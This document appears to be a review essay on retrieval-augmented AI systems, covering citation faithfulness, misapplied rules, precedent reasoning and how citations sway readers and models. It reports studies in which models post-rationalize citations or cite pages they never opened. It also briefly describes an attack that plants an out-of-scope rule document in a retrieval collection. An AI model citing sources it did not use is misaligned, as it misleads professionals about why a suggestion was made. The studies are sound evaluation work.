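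The check works well partly because a drug's name usually appears in both the question and the source. Similar checks could compare program versions or the courts that issued decisions. But a trial of the right drug may still not apply to a patient who is pregnant or much older than the people in the trial.

*Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes a broader form of the mistake in AI agents that search for answers. The researchers made small changes to questions so that the correct answers were different. When the search results included true evidence about the other version of a question, the agents became less accurate and sometimes gave that version's answer. For example, an agent asked for a child's dose might copy the adult dose from a reliable page. Telling the agents to check every condition in the question reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

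A model may apply a rule to the wrong case even when it can detect the mismatch. *Right Facts, Wrong Rule* (2026) treats this mistake as a security problem, in which an attacker adds a document containing a rule that is valid only within certain limits, and the model applies it outside them. When asked directly, models could correctly identify that the rule didn't apply, yet they still gave the wrong answer when responding normally. Separately checking whether each rule applied reduced the errors, and the models could still use legitimate evidence. The experiments assumed that the attacker's document was already in the collection, so they don't show how often such attacks would succeed in practice.

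Searching past medical conversations raises the same problem. In *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization*, clinicians rated answers with retrieval as more accurate and better overall than answers without it. The remaining failures included retrieving text that resembled the question but wasn't clinically relevant, and retrieving text about a different stage of care. Retrieval helped less with vague complaints such as "unexplained fatigue", for which the search returned little specific guidance.

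### Accurate answers that mislead

An answer that cites a source about the right treatment can also mislead a patient by leaving out important context. In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) examined answers to 178 searches on Google's AI Overview and Perplexity. Thirty-nine of the searches concerned 13 diagnoses that are controversial in the medical literature, and the other 139 concerned 28 procedures, such as breast biopsies.

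| What the answer mentioned | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis is disputed, when the search gave only its name | 100% | 100% |
| The diagnosis is disputed, when the search asked for its symptoms | 56% | 69% |
| Statistics, when the search asked about a procedure's complications | 4% | 5% |
| The procedure's benefits, when the search asked about its complications | 6% | 10% |

The first two rows show that both systems could find the controversy but often left it out when the search was worded as if the condition were real. A patient who already believes in a doubtful diagnosis is more likely to look up its symptoms, so the people who most needed the warning were less likely to get it.

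The systems also cited different sources depending on whether the query was about why a procedure was safe or why it was dangerous. Wong and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of pages both answers cited by the number of different pages cited in total. If each answer cited seven pages and two were shared, the score would be 2/12, or 0.17. Google's average was 0.16 and Perplexity's was 0.31. When both answers cited the same page, they used very different parts of it. A worried patient and a confident one could therefore each get an answer with real citations and miss the evidence that the other received.

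In response to the search "should i get double mastectomy for cancer", the answer cited a source for the statement that many patients choose to have both breasts removed for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer's return. It left out the source's qualification that the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with particular genetic mutations. The sentence about patients' reasons is true, but without the qualification it could suggest that those patients were right about the benefit. The qualification would also have helped a reader see whether the evidence in favor of surgery applied to her.

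Wong and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the answers, spot-checked its labels, and settled the uncertain cases themselves. Both search products have changed since then, so the percentages are out of date. The analysis measured the content of the answers but did not measure what patients concluded from them. It is still reasonable to expect a list of complications to include how common they are, because a patient cannot weigh a risk without knowing how likely it is.

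### Deciding new cases by comparing them with old ones

These failures suggest making the comparison between cases a separate step. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested this on decisions about online content. Online communities usually publish rules for moderators, but people interpret the rules differently, and some of a community's standards never get written down. The method, which the researchers first described in 2023, uses past decisions instead:

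1. A program retrieves the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new one.
2. A person or a language model marks each case as a precedent or as one that doesn't apply. A case doesn't apply if it differs in a way that defeats the argument for the old decision.
3. A program derives the new decision from the decisions in the cases marked as precedents.

In the first of two tasks, 35 members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments. In the second, two groups totaling 60 people, recruited online, rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. One group had been exposed to toxic content before, and the other had also been its target. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of decisions that matched the community's or group's original ones. For comparison, other people and models made the decisions using written rules.

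The table shows how many percentage points higher accuracy was with past cases than with rules.

| Community or group | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus (Reddit) | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games (Reddit) | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole (Reddit) | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Exposed to toxic content, not targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Exposed to toxic content and targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The gains were statistically significant for every group except AmItheAsshole, where users ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's moderators tolerate ambiguous comments, so precedents have less to clarify. The study had few people per community, so the sizes of their gains are uncertain. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting cases that didn't apply, because past decisions contain information about a community that isn't in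 its written rules.

After marking the precedents, the human participants also made their own decisions, which didn't have to follow the precedents. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. People apparently judged the old cases well but then failed to use those judgments, much as the models in *Right Facts, Wrong Rule* recognized that a rule didn't apply but used it anyway. AmItheAsshole was again the exception, with free decisions 20.0 points more accurate than rule-based ones.

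Content moderation suits this method because a comment's text contains most of what a moderator needs to know. Chen and Zhang note that the text of their cases contains all the facts, while incident reports and patients' messages often leave some out.

### Distinguishing a precedent

When lawyers reject an old case because it differs from the new one, they call this distinguishing the precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains it with a case about a trustee, a person who manages property for someone else. The trustee wrongly gives the property away, and a court rules that the recipient must return it because she paid nothing for it.

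In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing, but she has since used the property as security for a loan. Although the earlier ruling seems to cover her, the court can let her keep the property by pointing to the loan and making a narrower ruling for recipients who relied on the gift in a way that would leave them worse off if they had to return it.

Two rules limit how far a court can depart from an earlier ruling. The new ruling must keep all the facts that the earlier one depended on, though it can add others, and it must be consistent with the earlier result. A judge can therefore add an exception for people who relied on a gift, but cannot adopt a reason that would have let the first recipient keep the property too.

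The same reasoning applies to the two patients who asked about ibuprofen, the second of whom took warfarin. A system could distinguish the old reply by stating that its advice doesn't cover patients on blood thinners. The old reply remains correct for the first patient, and a clinician can check in seconds whether the new patient's medication list includes a blood thinner.

Case Law Grounding saves effort by having the person or model mark whether a case applies without explaining why. When a professional has to check the suggestion, the explanation would probably be worth the extra work, because a bare "doesn't apply" gives them no reasoning to test.

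In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find the differences that matter between a new case and a precedent. Each question gave four facts for each case and labeled every fact by the side it helped. A difference counted as a distinction if it weakened the comparison for the side that had won the precedent. This happened when the new case lacked a fact that had helped the winner or contained a new fact that helped the other side.

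Suppose a company once won a trade secrets lawsuit against a former employee who had signed a promise of secrecy. In a new lawsuit, the employee signed nothing. The company can downplay this distinction if another fact serves the same purpose as the promise, such as a written warning that the information was confidential. Otherwise, the employee can emphasize the missing promise. The researchers called a distinction significant if one side could emphasize it and the other could not downplay it.

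Six models answered 253 questions for each of three tasks. They were highly accurate at listing distinctions. When they had to decide whether a given distinction could be emphasized or downplayed, they were right 65% to 92% of the time. When they had to list all the significant distinctions, their accuracy fell to between 11% and 34%.

The last task was strict, because one missing or extra item made the whole answer wrong. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best available, so current models may do much better. The test was also easier than legal work in one respect, because the models were given a diagram showing which facts served the same legal purpose and had to apply those relationships without working them out themselves.

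### Who decides which similarities matter

Real disputes don't come with such a diagram. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay comparing judges with AI models, describes this as the main difficulty with guiding models by past cases. Any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so someone has to decide which ones matter. The essay draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote that analogy needs "a theory of relevant similarities and differences" and cannot supply one itself.

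Sunstein (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning*, divides a legal analogy into five steps. The lawyer identifies the features of an old case, finds some of them in the new one, notes how the law treated the old case, works out a principle that explains that treatment, and applies the principle to the new case. Sunstein considers finding the principle the hardest step. Judges make this easier by publishing their reasons, though research tools can still misread a holding. The physician who approved ibuprofen for the first patient checked the chart but didn't say so in the reply, so a system that retrieves the reply would have to guess the principle behind it.

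Even a detailed judgment may support several principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a woman became ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable. The ruling could cover drinks, things people consume, articles for human use, or anything that can injure someone if its maker is careless. A person injured by a badly made shampoo could rely on the last two versions but not the first. The judge's reasoning usually favors one of these versions, but not always.

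Caputo discusses a simpler example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. A father takes off his hat before entering a church to show his son how to behave. The son cannot tell from this act alone which features to copy. Hart answered that examples need rules to guide their interpretation. Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, thought that people understand such a practice through the value it serves, in this case courtesy. Sunstein prefers to build narrow principles from particular decisions, partly because people can often agree on a result without agreeing on the deepest reason for it. He later conceded that some theory is also necessary.

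The three disagreed, but none thought that resemblance alone was enough. A similarity search effectively relies on resemblance alone, because it uses one fixed measure to select the old cases a person or model will see. If that measure ranks the relevant precedent 40th, carefully comparing the first 15 cases won't recover it.

One solution is to have experts choose the relevant features in advance. Caputo describes a project in which legal experts identified features such as a user's location and whether vulnerable people were involved. A language model then varied these features, for example by changing someone's age, so that people could judge where the answer should change. Caputo objects that this limits the system to differences the experts thought of, and prefers broader public discussion. Caputo has since begun working with the project's researchers.

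That objection is stronger for a community's values than for technical questions. The public has a claim to a say in what counts as fair, but knowing that warfarin matters when prescribing ibuprofen takes medical training. *Analogy Expertise and Experience* also argues that in law, the similarities a person notices depend on legal knowledge and experience. A list of features from experienced technicians would probably improve the search for old repairs, though it would still miss faults that none of them had seen.

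Sunstein (2001) argued in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* that computers of the time could not reason by analogy because they could not identify the principle that links or separates cases. Current models can readily propose such principles, but checking whether a proposed principle is the right one is harder, since an old case may fit several equally well.

### When the old decision was wrong

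Case Law Grounding treats past decisions as reliable. Its tests couldn't show whether this was justified, because the precedents and the test cases came from the same sets of past judgments. If moderators had unfairly removed one group's comments, a new decision that followed theirs would have counted as accurate.

Courts sometimes have to follow a precedent even if it was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this by separating two kinds of authority. A decision has practical authority if it helps to make the law what it is, so later courts must follow it whether or not they agree. It has theoretical authority if there are good reasons to believe it was correct, such as the evidence available to the people who made it. In common-law systems, precedents have practical authority. A higher court can overrule a precedent, but a lower court has to follow or distinguish it.

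A repair note has only theoretical authority, so it deserves weight only if the repair was probably right and the same conditions still hold. Past content moderation decisions fall in between, because users have some claim to consistent treatment even when they disagree with a decision.

This difference affects how a system should use the cases it retrieves. Making precedents binding improved accuracy in four of the five groups, but decisions that agreed with past ones scored higher on that measure. For repairs or medical advice, binding people to old decisions would also make them repeat old mistakes. The system should instead let the professional reject a case because it differs from the new one or because the earlier decision was wrong, and it should record which reason applied.

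A past case marked as different from the current one can still be used for other cases it fits, but a wrong decision needs a warning wherever it appears. In the pump example, someone who later found the loose terminal would have to correct the note that credited the new bearing.

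## Whether models use the passages they cite and whether readers check them

A professional who sees a citation next to a suggestion will probably assume that the suggestion came from the cited text, and can check it against that text. But even when the source is real and supports the claim, the model may have answered from memory and added the citation afterwards, and the reader may never open the source.

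The experiments in this section used encyclopedia passages, web pages and research papers, not records of past cases.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues distinguish two properties that earlier research had often confused. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model also relied on that source to produce it.

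Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" Suppose the search returns one document stating that Berlin is the capital and another stating that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin", and its citation could have come about in three ways:

- The model took the answer from the first document and cited it, so the citation is correct and faithful.
- The model knew the answer from training, found that the first document agreed, and cited it. The citation is correct but unfaithful.
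- The model knew the answer and cited the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin". The citation is neither correct nor faithful.

Post-rationalization means attaching a citation to an answer the model already had. The output looks the same whether or not the model used the document it cites, so comparing the answer with the source can't show whether the model used it. Wallat and colleagues point out that a system that searches for sources only after writing always produces unfaithful citations. Citing while writing makes faithful citations possible but doesn't guarantee them.

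One way to test whether a model used a source is to change the source and see whether the answer changes. Lewis and colleagues did this by swapping one year's copy of Wikipedia for another. An unchanged answer is hard to interpret, because the model may have used the source the first time and its memory the second. Wallat and colleagues therefore added irrelevant text and checked whether the citation changed. If the answer stays the same, the model shouldn't cite the irrelevant text.

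### Planting words in other passages

Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The model answered real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages in its prompt. The researchers then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, added it to the end of another passage, and asked the question again.

For example, the model correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the Rocky films. When the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage too.

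The table covers the tests in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer.

| Passage that received the phrase | Tests | Times the model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage from another question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A relevant passage the model had not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The researchers also checked whether the altered passages could have supplied the answer. When the model received only the altered passage, it reproduced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it received passages it had originally cited. Most of the altered passages therefore probably didn't contain the claim.

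Wallat and colleagues summarize their result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The 57% is the share of altered passages that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that were post-rationalized. The model could also cite several passages for one phrase. In the Apollo Creed example, it kept its two original citations and added a bad one.

### Search agents trained to answer correctly

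Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They altered a passage by inserting four consecutive words from the model's own sentence. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original source to cite the altered passage.

They also added a control, because a model might cite the passage even without the planted words:

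effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

In the main test, the words were added to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that sentence. The second term is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original prompt, so the model gives its original answer. For random passages, the second term was 0.2%.

The control mattered most for passages the model had already cited for another sentence. When a citation anywhere in the answer counted, the original model cited 79% to 90% of these passages after planting. It cited all of them without planting, so the high rates were not evidence of post-rationalization.

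In one case from the main test, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

The table shows how often this happened. The last three columns cover search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding final answers that matched a reference.

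| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the original model's rate on Wikipedia questions at roughly one citation in seven. That fits two of the three Wikipedia datasets, but the combined rate for all three was 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. Khan and Bhuyan can't explain why the rate was so much lower for web pages.

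Training for correct answers did not make citations more faithful. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the original model on any of the four datasets. R-Search did worse on all four, although only its 3.0-point increase on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more.

This makes sense because the training never penalized a wrong citation. Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test during training and penalizing a model when its citation follows the planted words. Developers would need to vary where they put the words, or a model could learn to ignore the end of each passage.

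The result may not hold when agents choose their own sources. All four models received the same five passages and could not search, although the agents had learned to answer by searching repeatedly.

What a moved citation proves is also debatable. The models had instructions to use only the passages, and the altered passage contained some of the answer's words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing it could count as following instructions, but they didn't check by hand how often that reading applies.

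A moved citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model could have learned from the article that Ledger played the Joker, then chosen a citation by matching words. Conversely, a post-rationalized citation might stay in place if the real source matches the sentence best. The one-in-seven figure is therefore better evidence of how easily stray words can divert a citation than of how often models answer from memory.

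### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with a document about something else. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured how this changed its tendency to add a citation. This technique is called activation patching.

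Many parts of the model affected whether it cited the document. One important signal linked the name "Uganda" in the document to the same name in the question. Copying the activity at the name's position in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers had expected.

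A 20% boost to the parts that promoted citation restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were right. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on matching names and may run in parallel with answering instead of following from it.

The evidence for a parallel process is limited because the researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers. In a harder test with several documents, amplifying the same parts also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, which suggests that citing and answering partly overlap.

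The irrelevant documents in the main experiment were about other subjects, so matching names was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would cite a document that discusses Uganda but never mentions its capital. A factory's records pose this harder problem, because hundreds of notes might name the same pump.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are small, old models, and newer ones may choose citations more carefully. For newer systems, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports a simpler measure, the share of cited pages that research agents opened. Depending on the dataset, this was 9% to 19% for OpenAI's Luna, 16% to 30% for OpenAI's Sol, 1.1% to 3.5% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5, and 0.2% to 2.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

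Despite these low rates, the agents may have received text from the pages they cited, because search results can include it. Anthropic encrypts its search results, so the researchers couldn't see how much text its models received. Researchers could still prove some citations unfaithful from a log of what an agent received, because a page can't have influenced an answer if none of its text reached the model.

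### When an unfaithful citation matters

A correct citation is usually enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true. Anyone who opens the document about Germany's capital will find that it is Berlin, even if the model didn't get the answer from that document. Similarly, a court must follow a binding precedent even if the lawyer citing it settled on the argument before finding it.

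Faithfulness matters more when the reader takes the citation as the reason for a suggestion. Suppose the pump system's model learned in training that dry bearings often cause overload trips, and it cited note 4417 because the note mentions a dry bearing. The technician might think the factory's own experience prompted the suggestion, but the model would have made it even if the record contained twenty loose terminals for every dry bearing. The citation would be correct, but it would make the suggestion look better supported than it is.

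Faithfulness also matters when someone corrects the record. Removing a mistaken note should stop a system that relies on its notes from repeating the mistake, but a model answering from memory may keep giving the same advice and cite another note. The factory could test this by hiding the cited note, along with any others that support the suggestion, and asking again. If the suggestion doesn't change, it probably didn't depend on those notes.

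Wallat and colleagues propose that an answer from the model's memory should have no citation or list "model memory" as its source. This would help readers decide how much weight to give a suggestion. But the model would need to identify where its answer came from, and matching names or words wouldn't show this.

### How citations affect trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect readers. They recruited 303 people online, and each asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers shortened to at most three sentences. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

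The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see no citations, one, or five. The citations were either to relevant web pages or to pages retrieved for other people's questions. GPT-4 had not used even the relevant pages, because the system searched for them after GPT-4 had answered.

| Citations per answer | Average trust | Participants who checked at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | – |
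| One | 8.10 | 24 of 96 |
| Five | 8.17 | 59 of 101 |

After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. Random citations raised trust by 0.27 points less than relevant ones, a gain of only about 0.13 points over no citations. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent, so it probably overstates how certain these estimates are.

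Ding and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their claim that trust rose even when the citations were random. Their only direct comparison between random citations and none used random-citation answers that participants had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, which was not a significant difference.

Participants checked a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had at least one (9.8%). Checking meant holding the mouse over a citation number to see the page's address, not opening the page. Some checks may have been accidental, especially when an answer had five citation numbers.

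Participants tended to give lower ratings to the answers they checked. They chose when to check, and had more reason to do so when they already doubted an answer, so the lower ratings don't show that checking reduces trust. Men, liberals and city residents also checked more often, so those who checked differed from those who didn't. Participants who checked a random citation didn't trust the chatbot less on later questions, which suggests that checking had little effect.

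There is stronger evidence that readers don't distinguish good links from bad ones. In a preregistered experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Reference links raised trust in the answers, and invalid or made-up links raised it as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people with less education.

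The experiment shows that a link can raise trust without giving the reader any evidence. It doesn't show that bad links made people believe false statements, because the answers were the same with good links and bad ones. Li and Aral also found that people with more trust in AI answers clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results, so a click doesn't necessarily mean the reader checked carefully.

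### How often readers open sources

In everyday searches, readers almost never open the cited pages. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits and in 15% of visits to pages without an Overview.

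The 1% figure may be somewhat low because the researchers collected the Overviews in April, after the searches, and counted only the first three cited links. But clicks would still be rare even at several times that rate.

People also seldom open sources when their task is to judge an answer's accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge answers from nine chatbots. The students interacted most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references.

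Surveys give a higher figure because they count people instead of visits. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users in a British survey said they click through to links, which could include people who do so only once a month.

We can learn little about professionals from these studies. A lawyer who risks a fine has more reason to open a source than someone settling an argument about a film. Still, the lawyer in *Farris* spent six hours adding to his draft without catching three false quotations. Bagar's developers said links to old fixes made them trust suggestions more, but that doesn't show how often they opened the links.

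Designers can make checking easier by showing the evidence next to the claim, as systems with verbatim quotes do. The students previewed references with the mouse more often than they clicked on them, so a preview containing the relevant passage might get more attention than a link.

### How citations sway models

Since people rarely check citations, developers may want a second model to check them. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested whether the mere presence of a citation affects a model's judgment. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains 220,564 prompts about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each prompt pairs a true or false claim with a real or fake citation that gives an author, a publication and a year but none of the source's text.

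Seven models responded to these prompts and to the same claims without citations. A small LLM judge, given the correct labels, decided whether each response contained a hallucination. Denying a true claim could count as a hallucination. The table shows how citations changed the hallucination rate.

| Claim | Citation | Change compared with no citation |
|---|---|---|
| True | Fake | Rose by 3.2 to 22.3 percentage points in all seven models |
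| True | Real | Rose by 2.8 to 15.6 points in six of seven |
| False | Fake | Fell by 6.5 to 13.9 points in three models, rose by up to 4.6 in three, and barely changed in one |
| False | Real | Fell in some models and rose in others |

A fake citation, for example, raised GPT-5.4 mini's hallucination rate on true claims from 17.6% to 37.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 32.1% to 47.1%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, although the test didn't include the strongest models. The journal's prestige made no consistent difference.

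Khurana and colleagues describe these results as the effect of authority on models, but that doesn't fit all of them. When claims came with fake citations, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini did worse on true claims and better on false ones. This could happen if the citations made the models more likely to reject any claim, which is the opposite of deferring to a source.

Some of those rejections may have been reasonable. A statement that a paper reports a fact is false if the paper doesn't exist, even if the fact is true. Citations that opened the sentence with "According to" tended to cause the most hallucinations, perhaps because this wording makes the source part of the claim.

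The general knowledge results need particular caution. With fake citations, the hallucination rate on true claims was at least 77% in two models. But half of the fake citations came from a different field than the claim, and a model could reasonably reject a law journal as the source for a fact about a film. The "real" citations for general knowledge also came from other fields, so the publications existed but didn't support the claims.

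The results still matter when one model reviews another's work. A reviewing model that sees a cited draft without the sources is in much the same position as the models in AuthorityBench. It might reject a true statement or accept a false one because of the citation, regardless of what the source contains.

It is safer to give the reviewing model the retrieved passage without its author, title and publication, much as the guideline experiments did with their judge. Details that show whether the source fits the case, such as the drug tested in a trial, have to stay.

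AuthorityBench didn't test models that had the source text, so it's unclear how much a citation would affect their verdicts. Developers could measure this in their own systems by running each check twice, with and without the citation details, and counting how often the verdict changes.
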